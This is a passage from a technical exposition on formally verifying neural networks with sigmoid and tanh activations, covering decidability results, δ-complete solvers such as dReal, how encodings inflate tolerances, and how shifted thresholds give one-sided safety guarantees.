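The proof uses the activations to build a logarithm. For x between 0 and 1, the inverse of the sigmoid is ln x − ln(1 − x), and twice the inverse of tanh is ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x). Subtracting the second from the first gives ln x − ln(1 + x), and adding NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x) gives ln x. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) equals ln x.

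A query that can express logarithms can express multiplication, because c = ab for positive numbers exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b. It can also express exponentials, because y = exp(x) exactly when x = ln y. But a verification query can only express that a suitable input exists, while Tarski's statements may alternate "for all" and "there is" many times. Isac and colleagues handle this difference with another result of Macintyre and Wilkie, which reduces the full problem to statements that begin only with "there is" and use the function exp(1/(1 + x²)).

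The translation from verification to Tarski's question works for networks with only sigmoid or tanh, but the proof in the other direction needs NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues leave removing that requirement to future work. Verification of pure tanh networks could therefore be decidable even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. The queries in the proof are more general than most specifications because they place no bounds on the inputs and require exact equalities, for instance between the outputs of a sigmoid neuron and a tanh neuron.

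Isac and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers when the statements can include sine as well as the exponential function and the constants π and ln 2. Sine is zero at infinitely many evenly spaced points, so formulas can use it to pick out the whole numbers. On a bounded region, a sine neuron crosses zero only finitely many times, so the proof doesn't show that the sine networks tested by Shi and colleagues can't be verified exactly.

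### One hidden layer

For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, exact verification needs no unproved conjecture. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), a paper on systems in which a network controls a machine such as a car or quadrotor, proves this when each input ranges over a fixed interval and the specification is a polynomial statement about the outputs. The hidden layer's weights must also be rational, as must eᵇ for every bias b in that layer and e^(α/d) for every endpoint α of an input interval, where d is the product of the weights' denominators.

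The proof removes the exponentials by a change of variables. A neuron with weights 1/2 and 1/3, for example, outputs

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵇ · e^(−x₁/2) · e^(−x₂/3)).

Here d = 6. With u₁ = e^(−x₁/6) and u₂ = e^(−x₂/6), the output becomes 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇu₁³u₂²), which contains only whole powers of the variables, so Tarski's algorithm for polynomials applies. The specification can involve only the outputs, because a condition that also involved x₁ would bring back a logarithm of u₁.

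Ivanov and colleagues' assumption on the parameters excludes stored networks with non-zero biases from their theorem, because computers store biases as rational numbers and eᵇ is irrational for every rational b except zero. They call the assumption mild because arbitrarily small changes to a network can satisfy it. But even a tiny change can alter the verdict when m* = 0. If m* is not zero, a small enough change is harmless, but the halving loop already reaches a verdict without it.

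The change is unnecessary when all the weights, biases and interval endpoints are rational. The exponentials are then whole powers of one number, t = e^(1/D), for some whole number D. Tarski's method reduces the specification to whether certain polynomials with integer coefficients are positive, negative or zero at t. By the same nineteenth-century theorem, t is not a root of any such polynomial unless all its coefficients are zero, so a close enough approximation of t determines every sign. This argument also covers tanh, since tanh(y) = 2σ(2y) − 1, so it can decide the three-neuron example with m* = 0.

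With a second hidden layer, the change of variables no longer removes the exponentials, because the second layer applies them to the outputs of the first. Ivanov and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for deeper sigmoid networks, assuming Schanuel's conjecture is true.

Ivanov and colleagues ran their experiments with Flow*, a tool that encloses all the states a system can reach but doesn't guarantee a verdict. In one test, a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons had to drive an underpowered car up a hill with a reward of at least 90. Flow* proved this for 12 of 13 intervals of starting positions, taking between 8 and 24 minutes for each. It failed on the remaining interval, from −0.60 to −0.59, and they then found that a car starting at −0.60 earned only 88. If the margin is the reward minus 90, m* was at most −2 on that interval, so a margin near zero doesn't explain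 the missing proof.

### A question with a gap

The zero-margin problem disappears if the verifier does not have to distinguish arbitrarily close cases. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm define δ-robust verification for a network, a region of inputs and an unsafe set of outputs. The answer must be "yes" if some output is within δ of the unsafe set, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ from it. In all other cases either answer is acceptable. This is called a promise problem, because an algorithm may assume that the cases in between never occur.

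If the network's only output is the margin f and the unsafe set is f ≤ 0, the answer must be "yes" when m* ≤ δ and "no" when m* > 2δ. With δ = 0.005, the answer for the earlier tanh example must be "yes" at c = 1.52, where m* = −0.0032, and "no" at c = 1.60, where m* = 0.0768. At c = 1.53, m* is 0.0068 and either answer is allowed. For the three-neuron example, where m* = 0, the answer must be "yes". But "yes" doesn't prove a violation, because it is also required when 0 < m* ≤ δ. δ-complete solvers give similar two-valued answers.

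Branch-and-bound can answer the tolerant question by running until U − L ≤ δ, regardless of the sign of m*. It then answers "yes" if U ≤ 2δ and "no" otherwise. If m* ≤ δ, then U ≤ L + δ ≤ m* + δ ≤ 2δ, so the answer is "yes". If m* > 2δ, then U > 2δ, so the answer is "no". Stopping at a slightly smaller gap leaves room for rounding errors. The argument with t and −t no longer applies, because any two values of m* that require different answers are more than δ apart.

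An algorithm can therefore always answer the tolerant question, but it may take very long. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm prove that the problem is NP-complete for networks with at most six neurons in each hidden layer. The result covers tanh, sigmoid, GELU and most other common smooth activations. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in time bounded by a power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

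The certificate is an input x. The checker computes the network's output to within δ/4 and accepts x if the result is within 1.5δ of the unsafe set. For a valid certificate, the computed output is at most 1.25δ from the unsafe set, while in a "no" case it is more than 1.75δ away for every input. An approximate evaluation is enough because of the gap between δ and 2δ.

The hard cases come from ReLU networks with four neurons per layer, built so that either some output reaches the unsafe set or every output stays at least a fixed distance away from it. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm replace each ReLU layer with smooth neurons that approximate it. This takes two more neurons per layer, for a width of six, and adds a total error of at most δ/4, which is too small to move an output across that distance.

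The problem is hard even when the tolerance is fixed. For narrow ReLU networks with outputs between 0 and 1, estimating the smallest output to within a fixed error below 1/4 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Approximation is also hard for smooth networks of width six. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier proof that computing a network's range of outputs up to a tolerance is NP-complete, and the newer result shows that the problem remains hard when the width is restricted to six.

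Exact verification of smooth networks may have no algorithm. Adding a tolerance makes the problem decidable, but leaves it in the same complexity class as exact verification of ReLU networks, which is NP-complete even at width four. Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt, any verifier that solves the tolerant problem must take extremely long on some networks. Under a realistic time limit, those runs end undecided (budget-limited).

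These are worst-case results about networks built to simulate computing machines. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm acknowledge that their analysis doesn't by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

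## Solvers that answer only "safe" or "possibly unsafe"

The tolerant question always has an answer because, when m* lies in a narrow band, either answer is acceptable. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, apply the same idea to formulas in general. Their work concerns SMT solvers, programs that search for values of the variables that make a formula true. If such values exist, the formula is satisfiable. To verify a network with an SMT solver, the user asks it for a counterexample:

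some x in X has f(x) ≤ 0.

If this formula is unsatisfiable, the specification holds. An exact solver would answer "sat" or "unsat", but with smooth activations it might never finish. Gao and colleagues therefore replace "sat" with a weaker answer, so that a program can finish on every formula whose variables have bounded ranges.

### Weakening a formula

The δ-weakening of a formula lets every numerical constraint fail by up to δ, a positive number that the user chooses. An equation g = 0 becomes |g| ≤ δ, and an inequality g ≥ 0 becomes g ≥ −δ. The counterexample query becomes

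some x in X has f(x) ≤ δ.

Values that satisfy the original formula always satisfy the weakened one, but the reverse need not hold. A solver is δ-complete if it always stops with one of two correct answers:

- unsat: the formula is unsatisfiable.
- δ-sat: the δ-weakening of the formula is satisfiable.

For the counterexample query, unsat is correct when m* > 0 and δ-sat is correct when m* ≤ δ. If m* is positive but no larger than δ, both answers are correct and the solver may return either, so two δ-complete solvers can give different answers for the same network.

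Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, call this overlap a "grey area". They prove that if truth is undecidable for a class of formulas, then whether a formula in that class falls into the grey area is undecidable too, so a user can't in general check this beforehand.

### Why a program can always answer

In their proof that δ-complete solvers exist, Gao and colleagues describe a simple one for equations. The steps are the same for the query f(x) ≤ 0.

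The solver first needs a modulus of continuity for f, which bounds how fast f can change. For any positive number, the modulus gives a distance such that f differs by less than that number between any two inputs closer together than the distance. The solver uses it to choose a grid on X fine enough that every x in X has a grid point a with |f(x) − f(a)| < δ/4. It then computes f at every grid point to within δ/8 and compares each result with δ/2.

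Suppose that some computed value is below δ/2. The true value at that grid point is then below δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8. This is less than δ, so the grid point satisfies the weakened query and the solver returns δ-sat. (If X excludes its own boundary and the grid point lies on it, a nearby point inside X will do, because 5δ/8 leaves some room below δ.)

Now suppose that every computed value is at least δ/2. The true value at each grid point is then above δ/2 − δ/8 = 3δ/8. Between grid points, f drops by less than δ/4, so f is above 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8 on the whole region. No counterexample exists, and the solver returns unsat.

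In the earlier tanh example, where f(x) = c − tanh(2x + 1) + tanh(2x − 1), the slope of f is at most 2 in absolute value, so about 760 grid points are enough for δ = 0.01. For c = 1.528, m* is 0.0048, which is only 0.0002 below the threshold δ/2 = 0.005. The solver may compute f with an error of up to 0.00125, so it can return either unsat or δ-sat, depending on the direction of the rounding error.

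The grid method is useful only as a proof. If each of ten inputs needed 760 grid positions, the solver would have to evaluate f more than 10²⁸ times.

### Branch-and-prune

Practical solvers use branch-and-prune, which works with boxes instead of grid points. A box assigns an interval to every variable. The solver uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with whole ranges of numbers, to find an interval that contains every value of f on the box. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, give a short version of the algorithm for one equation. Adapted to the counterexample query, it reads:

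```
boxes ← {X}
while boxes is not empty
    take a box B off the list
    B ← prune(B)
    if B is empty: go on to the next box
    if the computed interval for f on B is wider than δ:
        cut B in two; add both halves to the list
    else: return δ-SAT, B
return UNSAT
```

Pruning removes parts of a box that cannot contain a solution. Gao and colleagues give the example x − y² = 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. If y is between 2 and 4, x − y² lies between −15 and −2, so it cannot equal zero. The solver can therefore shrink the range of y to [0, 2] without splitting the box.

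For formulas with "or", such as "class 2 or class 3 scores at least as high as the correct class", a second solver chooses which constraints to satisfy, and branch-and-prune checks that choice.

Gao and colleagues require three things of a pruning rule, and show by example what goes wrong without each:

1. The pruned box must lie inside the original box. Otherwise, the rule could keep returning the initial box, and the solver would never stop.
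2. If anything remains of the box, the computed interval for the left-hand side of each equation on the remainder must contain zero. Otherwise, a rule could shrink the box from −1 to 1 for the equation x² + 1 = 0 to the single point x = 1. The solver would return δ-sat, although x² + 1 equals 2 there, which is wrong for every δ below 2.
3. Pruning must never remove a solution. Otherwise, a rule could empty every box, and the solver would always return unsat.

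They state that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for δ-completeness, as long as the solver splits boxes finely enough. But their proof also needs the computed intervals to approach the true range of f as the boxes shrink. A solver that computed the interval from −10 to 10 for every box and never pruned anything would meet all three conditions, yet it would return δ-sat for x² + 1 = 0 once the boxes were small enough. Ordinary interval arithmetic avoids this problem for the usual functions. The version above also avoids the wrong answer because it checks the width of the computed interval, but it would run forever if the intervals never narrowed.

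### Five limits, two answers

A run on the tanh example shows how the two answers relate to the three verdicts of branch-and-bound. The run uses δ = 0.01 and a simple pruning rule that discards a box if the computed interval for f lies entirely above zero and otherwise keeps the box unchanged.

On a box of width h, interval arithmetic gives the network's output g an upper bound of at most 2 tanh(1 + h). After eight rounds of halving, the boxes are 0.0074 wide and this bound is 1.5294. For c = 1.53, the solver then discards every box and returns unsat.

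For c = 1.526, the solver runs a ninth round. The boxes are then 0.0037 wide and the bound is 1.5263, still slightly too high to discard a box around x = 0. The computed interval for f on that box is about 0.006 wide, which is below δ, so the solver stops and returns δ-sat, although a tenth round would have completed the proof.

| Limit c | True m* | Correct answers | Answer in this run |
|---|---|---|---|
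| 1.60 | 0.0768 | unsat | unsat |
| 1.53 | 0.0068 | unsat or δ-sat | unsat |
| 1.526 | 0.0028 | unsat or δ-sat | δ-sat |
| 1.52 | −0.0032 | δ-sat | δ-sat |
| 1.50 | −0.0232 | δ-sat | δ-sat |

An unsat verdict is a proof that the specification holds, like "proved" in branch-and-bound. A δ-sat verdict can mean either that the specification is violated or that it holds by no more than δ. For c = 1.526, every input in the returned box satisfies the specification, so the solver's "solution" is not a counterexample.

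The user can test an input x̂ from the returned box, as in branch-and-bound. If f(x̂) is positive, the specification may still fail elsewhere, because the solver stops at the first small box it can't discard and may not have examined the others. Even for c = 1.50, it could stop at a box just outside the violating inputs, where f is slightly above zero.

A δ-sat answer with a harmless witness is therefore weaker than a tolerance-limited result, which guarantees that m* lies above −ε. After δ-sat, the user knows only that m* ≤ f(x̂), so m* could be −5.

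The proof in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* shows that a solver may compute more than it reports. Gao, Avigad and Clarke reduce each formula with bounded variables to a single number by replacing "and" and "for all" with a minimum, and "or" and "there is" with a maximum. For the statement "every x in X has f(x) > 0", that number is m*. Their algorithm estimates it to within about δ/4 and compares the estimate with about δ/2. With δ = 0.01, the estimate would clearly separate an m* of −0.0232 from one of 0.0028, but the two-valued answer shows only which side of the threshold the estimate falls on.

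### What dReal reports

Gao and his collaborators implemented the method in a solver called dReal. Its website describes the answers in the same terms as the 2012 paper. Unsat means the formula is unsatisfiable, and δ-sat comes with solutions that satisfy "a δ-perturbed form of the input formula". The default δ is 0.001.

According to the website, an unsat answer is exact and involves no numerical approximation. This exactness applies to the formula as the user wrote it. The website's example comes from an inequality in the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, and the input file replaces π with 3.14159265. Similarly, for a network, unsat covers only the weights and operations the user entered.

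dReal can write out a proof of an unsat answer for a separate program to check. In the example this check took less than 3 seconds, but the website warns that the checker may not finish on other problems. The checker handles only unsat answers. After δ-sat, the user has to test the returned solution.

A user could easily mistake such a solution for an exact one. An example Python program in the dReal code repository searches for x, y and z between 0 and 10 with sin x + cos y = z, using δ = 0.001. It prints three intervals, each less than 0.001 wide, without the label "δ-sat". The box they form contains exact solutions, and the two sides of the equation differ by less than 0.0005 everywhere in it. But dReal could print the same kind of intervals if only the weakened equation had a solution.

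In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) used dReal to check a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. A second network generated the camera images from the distance and the car's angle, so the solver searched over only two inputs. In their first experiment, they divided the range of positions into 400 cells and required the estimate to be within 0.25 metres of the true distance.

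For each cell, Serrano and colleagues report a proof, a counterexample or no decision. They describe dReal as returning SAT with concrete values that satisfy the formula, UNSAT, or unknown, but dReal's documentation offers no such exact SAT result. If a cell counts as a failure only because dReal returned δ-sat, the network may be correct throughout that cell. They also evaluated the centre of each cell before running the solver, and failures found this way are real, at least for the generated images.

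Whether a near miss with δ = 0.001 is trivial beside a permitted error of 0.25 metres depends on how the user translates the network into a formula.

### How the encoding changes δ

The δ-weakening depends on the scale of f, as the tolerance ε does, and also on how the constraint is written. The constraints f ≤ 0 and f³ ≤ 0 hold for the same inputs, but with δ = 0.001 the first becomes f ≤ 0.001 and the second becomes f³ ≤ 0.001, which is equivalent to f ≤ 0.1.

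For networks, a more important choice is how to encode the network. A user can write the whole network as one expression for f, and then δ applies directly to the margin. Alternatively, the user can introduce a variable for every neuron and connect the variables with equations. In this second encoding, δ applies to each equation separately, and later layers can magnify the errors of earlier ones.

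Consider a chain of three tanh neurons in which every weight is 5. With a constant b added at the output, the layered encoding is

z₁ = tanh(5x),
z₂ = tanh(5z₁),
z₃ = tanh(5z₂),
u = 5z₃ + b,
u ≤ 0.

The largest error that the weakening permits follows from a short calculation, which doesn't come from Gao and colleagues. Each step compares a variable with its true value for the same x, and uses the fact that the slope of tanh never exceeds 1:

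1. z₁ can be off by δ.
2. The error in z₁ changes tanh(5z₁) by up to 5δ, and the second equation adds δ, so z₂ can be off by 6δ.
3. In the same way, z₃ can be off by 5·6δ + δ = 31δ.
4. The output u can be off by 5·31δ + δ = 156δ.
5. The final inequality becomes u ≤ δ, which brings the total to 157δ.

A δ-sat answer therefore shows only that m* ≤ 157δ. With the whole network in one expression, it would show that m* ≤ δ.

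This worst case is nearly attainable. Suppose b = 0.15, X runs from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.001. The output rises with x, so the minimum margin is 0.15, at x = 0. But the weakened equations also allow x = 0 with z₁ = −0.001, z₂ ≈ −0.006, z₃ ≈ −0.031 and u ≈ −0.006. The solver may return δ-sat with these values, even though the specification holds everywhere with a margin of at least 150δ.

Adding a variable and an equation for each pre-activation raises the bound from 157δ to 312δ. With weights of 0.5 instead of 5, the bound for the original encoding is only 2.875δ, because each layer shrinks the errors it receives. In wider tanh networks, the largest sum of absolute weights entering any neuron in a layer replaces the 5.

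With ten tanh layers and weights of 5, the same calculation gives more than 12 million δ. The real error can't grow that large because tanh stays between −1 and 1, but it can still cover the network's whole output range. In that case, δ-sat gives no useful information about the margin.

A smaller δ compensates for the accumulated error but makes the run longer. To limit the total error in the three-layer chain to 0.001, the user needs a δ of about 0.0000064. With any encoding, the user can still test the returned x on the real network, as with E-Globe.

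Short queries largely avoid the problem. *LinSyn* (2022), a method for finding linear bounds on unusual activation functions, uses dReal to check one activation's bounds at a time, so errors don't pass from layer to layer. With δ = 10⁻⁷, it obtained tight bounds in an acceptable time.

### Is a nearly unsafe system unsafe?

Gao and colleagues defend δ-sat as a useful warning. They argue that a system "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice" if a small perturbation would make it unsafe. The user can set δ to the error the system is meant to tolerate. A δ-sat answer then means that the system is either unsafe or not robust enough.

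The argument is persuasive when the perturbation in the formula could occur in the real system. Gao and colleagues have in mind systems that move step by step, such as a vehicle under computer control. For each step, the formula contains an equation that determines the next state from the current one. Weakening this equation lets the next state differ from the predicted one by up to δ, as a gust of wind might push a vehicle off course. These errors can accumulate over many steps, as the effects of real gusts can.

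*Approximated Symbolic Computations over Hybrid Automata* (2013) describes an earlier proposal by Martin Fränzle, who observed that real systems combining continuous motion with discrete switches are always subject to noise. He modelled this noise by adding a small ball of possible disturbances to the system's motion.

The δ-weakening, by contrast, starts from the formula. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014), which applies the method to hybrid systems, states that the perturbations are syntactic, meaning they change the description of a system. How much they enlarge the set of possible trajectories depends on how the user writes that description.

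In a layered network encoding, the perturbation often has no physical counterpart. With δ = 0.001, the weakened formula describes a network in which every neuron can be wrong by 0.001 in the most harmful direction. Digital computers don't normally make errors that large, since rounding in common 32-bit arithmetic is closer to one part in ten million, though analogue hardware might. For the three-layer chain, a δ-sat answer could come entirely from neuron errors that don't occur in practice.

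If the whole network is one expression, δ is easier to interpret. It could be the largest error that an inaccurate actuator adds to the network's output, or the uncertainty about the exact safety limit. These meanings are less clear in a classifier, where f is a difference between scores.

The weakening can also leave out disturbances that do happen. Its definition keeps the variables' ranges fixed, so it doesn't cover an input slightly outside X. It can also understate a disturbance that acts continuously. *Descriptive Control Theory* (Gao, 2014) gives a formula in which the final state may differ slightly from the solution of a differential equation. Suppose the equation is dx/dt = x and a disturbance adds 0.001 to the rate of change for five units of time. The final state then shifts by 0.001·(e⁵ − 1), about 0.147, so allowing an error of 0.001 at the end would miss most of the effect.

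A single δ also applies the same number to a position in metres and an angle in radians, though an error of that size may be harmless in one and serious in the other. Gao's formula uses a separate bound for each constraint, so an engineer can match each bound to a known source of error.

The argument also applies to systems for which the solver answers "safe". In the run above, the specification held with a margin of 0.0068 for c = 1.53, and the solver returned unsat. Raising the output by 0.01 would make that system unsafe, so by the same reasoning it can hardly be called safe. Another δ-complete solver could have returned δ-sat. If engineers want a guarantee against disturbances, they have to include those disturbances in the formula or require a larger margin.

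Rejecting every system that gets a δ-sat answer is still safe, because a user who accepts only unsat never accepts a system that violates the formula. But it is a mistake to treat δ-sat as evidence of a failure, for example by counting δ-sat answers as violations when comparing two networks.

### When the exact answer matters

Gao and colleagues concede that the robustness argument doesn't help in theorem proving, where the question is whether a mathematical statement is exactly true. There, they suggest asking the solver for a counterexample and reducing δ after every δ-sat answer. If it returns unsat, it has proved the statement.

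The specification of a stored network is also an exact mathematical statement, so the same method applies. If m* is positive, the solver must return unsat once δ is smaller than m*. If the specification is false, the solver returns δ-sat at every δ, because unsat would be incorrect. Checking the returned inputs may reveal a real counterexample, but the solver could keep returning inputs that only come close to violating the specification.

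The user can remove this uncertainty with a second query, which asks the solver whether every x in X has f(x) > 0. For this query, unsat means that the specification is false, while δ-sat means that f never falls below −δ. Kong and colleagues extended branch-and-prune to formulas with "for all", so a δ-complete solver can handle this query. Their algorithm uses a stricter query in its search for counterexamples to avoid the near misses.

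Together, the two queries restore the three verdicts:

| Some x has f(x) ≤ 0 | Every x has f(x) > 0 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| unsat | δ-sat | proved |
| δ-sat | unsat | violated |
| δ-sat | δ-sat | undecided, with −δ ≤ m* ≤ δ |

These ranges assume that each formula uses f as a single expression. The two queries can't both return unsat, because one of the two statements must be true.

*Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (2013) describes the general version of this approach, in which a program runs a δ-complete procedure on a formula and its negation in parallel. If the program keeps reducing δ, it eventually decides every case except m* = 0, just like the halving loop.

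## When a stricter specification gives a one-sided guarantee

Someone who must approve or reject a system needs a rule for undecided cases. The rule can be useful if it gives a one-sided guarantee, meaning that one of its two answers is always right and the other can be wrong only when m* is within a known distance of zero. One such rule uses a strengthened specification, which requires f to exceed a positive threshold τ instead of zero.

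### Running the verifier on f − τ

The strengthened specification needs no new software. The user subtracts τ from the margin function and runs branch-and-bound on f − τ. If L and U still stand for the bounds on m* itself, the verdicts have these meanings:

- A proof requires L > τ, so m* > τ.
- A counterexample is a tested input x̂ with f(x̂) ≤ τ. It violates the original specification only if f(x̂) ≤ 0.
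- A tolerance-limited result requires L ≤ τ < U and U − L ≤ ε. Then m* ≥ L ≥ U − ε > τ − ε.

If τ ≥ ε, a tolerance-limited result implies m* > 0, and the user may accept the system as safe. If τ < ε, the result no longer guarantees m* > 0. In the tanh example with the limit c = 1.52, ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, a run could end with L = −0.0045 and U = 0.015. The threshold lies between these bounds and the gap is 0.0195, so the verdict is undecided. But m* is −0.0032, so the system violates its specification.

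The rule τ ≥ ε doesn't apply to runs that time out, because L may still be far below zero when they stop. Timeouts must therefore count as unsafe, which is a problem if a tool reports all undecided results in the same way. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues lists the statuses "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". The tool's branch-and-bound has no gap test, so no choice of τ makes "unknown" acceptable.

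### False alarms

The shift has a price, because the verifier now rejects some systems that meet the original specification. The earlier run on the tanh example proved that the output g never exceeds 1.5314 and found g(−0.05) = 1.5168. With τ = ε = 0.02, these bounds give the following verdicts:

| Limit c | True m* | Verdict on f | Verdict on f − 0.02 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.0768 | proved | proved | accept |
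| 1.55 | 0.0268 | proved | undecided | accept |
| 1.54 | 0.0168 | proved | undecided | accept |
| 1.53 | 0.0068 | undecided | counterexample | reject |
| 1.52 | −0.0032 | undecided | counterexample | reject |
| 1.50 | −0.0232 | counterexample | counterexample | reject |

For c = 1.55, the bounds on f − τ are −0.0014 and 0.0132, so the strengthened specification is undecided. The bounds on f are 0.0186 and 0.0332, which prove the original specification. For c = 1.53, the verifier reports x = −0.05 as a counterexample because the margin there, 0.0132, is below the threshold. This rejection is a false alarm because the system is safe.

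How many safe systems the user rejects depends on how they treat undecided results. If they accept the tolerance-limited ones, every rejection comes with an input whose margin is at most τ, so they reject safe systems only when m* is between 0 and τ. If they accept only proofs, they can reject safe systems with m* up to τ + ε, since an undecided result means m* ≤ U ≤ L + ε ≤ τ + ε. In the example, these limits are 0.02 and 0.04. Accepting only proofs would also mean rejecting the systems with c = 1.55 and c = 1.54, but every accepted system would have a minimum margin above τ.

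### When the shift adds nothing

In the table, the rule accepts exactly those systems that the ordinary run had already proved safe. Whenever the rule accepts a tolerance-limited result, L ≥ U − ε > τ − ε ≥ 0, so L is positive and the run has already proved the original specification. But the rule can reject a run that proves the original specification. If a run ends with L = 0.001 and U = 0.015, for example, then with τ = 0.02 its tested input counts as a counterexample to the stricter specification. A user who can read L and only wants to know whether m* is positive gains nothing from the shift and may lose some proofs.

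Such a user can get a one-sided guarantee by running the verifier on f and counting every undecided result as unsafe. If the verifier closes the gap before its budget runs out, false alarms occur only when m* is between 0 and ε. This range is as wide as the one for the shifted rule with τ = ε.

The threshold rule is useful when a tool reports U but not L, as the general algorithm of Bunel and colleagues does. With such a tool, only a U above ε proves the specification.

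A shift also helps when the system needs a reserve, for instance against rounding errors or an inaccurate model. The ordinary loop stops at the first positive L, however small, while a run on f − τ continues until L exceeds τ. Here only a proof of the strengthened specification is good enough, because an undecided result guarantees a reserve of only τ − ε, which is zero when τ = ε.

With a δ-complete solver, too, the stricter specification is needed only to guarantee a safety margin, because an unsat verdict already proves the original specification. If the solver checks whether some x in X has f(x) ≤ τ, unsat guarantees a margin of τ, but δ-sat shows only that m* ≤ τ + δ.

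### Making the violations exact

Sometimes a wrong rejection is worse than a missed violation. An engineer who searches for bugs, or a training program that learns from counterexamples, needs violations that are real. With a δ-complete solver, the user can get them by moving the threshold the other way and asking whether

some x in X has f(x) ≤ −δ.

The solver may accept an input that misses this constraint by up to δ, so a δ-sat answer shows that some input has f(x) ≤ −δ + δ = 0, which is a real violation. An unsat answer no longer rules out a violation, since it shows only that m* > −δ.

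In the tanh example with δ = 0.01, the solver must return δ-sat on the shifted query for c = 1.50, where m* is −0.0232. For c = 1.526, where m* is 0.0028 and the system is safe, it must return unsat, whereas the unshifted query returned δ-sat. For c = 1.52, where m* is −0.0032, either answer is correct, so the solver may return unsat and miss the violation.

The size of the shift depends on the encoding. In the chain of three tanh neurons with a separate equation for each layer, the errors could add up to 157δ, so a δ-sat answer proves a violation only if the user asks for u ≤ −157δ.

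Kong and colleagues' algorithm for formulas with "for all" needs to find real violations. It searches for an x such that f(x, y) ≥ 0 for every y, and discards values of x by finding a y that makes f negative. If the inner search used the query f < 0 with its usual error, it might return a y for which f is slightly positive. This y rules out no x, so the pruning stops after one pass. The outer search then keeps splitting boxes until one is small enough, and returns that box as δ-sat even if it contains no solution of the weakened formula.

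To prevent this, they ask for f ≤ −s and run the inner search with a smaller error δ′, where δ′ < s < δ. With δ = 0.001, for example, s could be 0.0005 and δ′ 0.0002. Any y that the inner search finds then has f ≤ −0.0003, so it does rule out some x. If the search finds none, f is above −0.0005 for every y, which is within the error of 0.001 the user allowed.

The next table lists what each rule guarantees, assuming that branch-and-bound has enough budget to close the gap and that f is a single expression in the solver's query.

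| Rule | Accepting shows | Rejecting shows | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-bound on f, undecided counts as unsafe | m* > 0 | m* ≤ ε | safe |
| Branch-and-bound on f, undecided counts as safe | m* > −ε | m* ≤ 0 | unsafe |
| Branch-and-bound on f − τ with τ ≥ ε, undecided counts as safe | m* > τ − ε ≥ 0 | m* ≤ τ | safe |
| Branch-and-bound on f − τ, undecided counts as unsafe | m* > τ | m* ≤ τ + ε | safe |
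| δ-complete solver, query f ≤ 0 | m* > 0 | m* ≤ δ | safe |
| δ-complete solver, query f ≤ −δ | m* > −δ | m* ≤ 0 | unsafe |

Gao states the underlying theorem for both strengthened and weakened statements. For any statement with bounded variables, one algorithm returns either "true" or "the strengthened statement is false", and another returns either "the weakened statement is true" or "false". For properties such as stability, he thinks engineers actually want to decide the strengthened version.

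A user who needs both kinds of certainty can run the last two queries in the table. If the first returns unsat, the specification holds, and if the second returns δ-sat, it fails. In the remaining case, −δ < m* ≤ δ. Running a query and its negation gives the same three verdicts, but both queries here only require the solver to search for an x that meets a condition, so it doesn't have to handle "for all".

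### Specifications with several parts

Many specifications have the form "whenever this condition holds, the output must meet that requirement". Suppose a collision-avoidance network must command a turn of more than 3 degrees whenever another aircraft is at most 500 metres away. The stricter version makes the requirement stronger and applies it in more situations. It could require a turn of more than 3.2 degrees whenever the other aircraft is at most 510 metres away.

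Tightening both numbers would be a mistake, because the rule would then apply only within 490 metres. The verifier would not check distances between 490 and 500 metres, so a proof would no longer imply the original specification.

The margin function shows why the premise has to widen. Let the premise be p(x) ≥ 0 and the conclusion q(x) > 0. The specification holds at x if the premise is false or the conclusion is true, so its margin is

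f(x) = max(−p(x), q(x)).

Requiring f > τ means that p < −τ or q > τ. In other words, q must exceed τ whenever p ≥ −τ.

An "if" contains an implicit negation, and a negation reverses the effect of a shift. Kong and colleagues therefore remove all negations before shifting any inequalities, for example by rewriting "not t > 0" as −t ≥ 0. They can then shift every inequality in the same direction. Without this step, a program could weaken part of a specification while its user believed the specification was becoming stricter.

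When several requirements must all hold, the stricter specification requires each to hold with its own threshold. When they are joined by "or", at least one must meet its threshold at each input, and it can be a different one at different inputs. Suppose class 2 or class 3 must outscore class 1 for every x between −1 and 1, and their leads over class 1 are 0.005 + x and 0.005 − x. The larger lead is 0.005 + |x|, so the original specification holds everywhere. With τ = 0.02, the stricter specification fails for x between −0.015 and 0.015, where the larger lead switches from class 3 to class 2 and both leads are below 0.02. Requiring the same class to outscore class 1 on the whole region would be a different specification, which this network violates.

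An equality requirement cannot be made stricter in this way. Kong and colleagues treat h = 0 as the two requirements h ≥ 0 and −h ≥ 0. Strengthening both gives h ≥ τ and h ≤ −τ, which no value of h can satisfy together. If a specification requires an output to equal some target, the engineer first has to choose a permitted deviation w. The engineer can then tighten |h| < w to |h| < w − τ, as long as τ is smaller than w.

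This also matters for queries that describe a network layer by layer, because the layers are equations too. To make every violation exact, the user must shift only the final inequality. A program that strengthened every constraint would also strengthen z = tanh(y) and make the query unsatisfiable. The solver would then return unsat for any network, including one with large violations.

Neither strengthening nor weakening changes the ranges of the variables, so an engineer who wants to cover inputs slightly outside X has to enlarge X.

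### A threshold needs a unit

Like the tolerance, a threshold depends on the scale of f. If a developer multiplies all of a classifier's scores by ten, requiring the new margin to exceed 0.02 is the same as requiring the old one to exceed 0.002.

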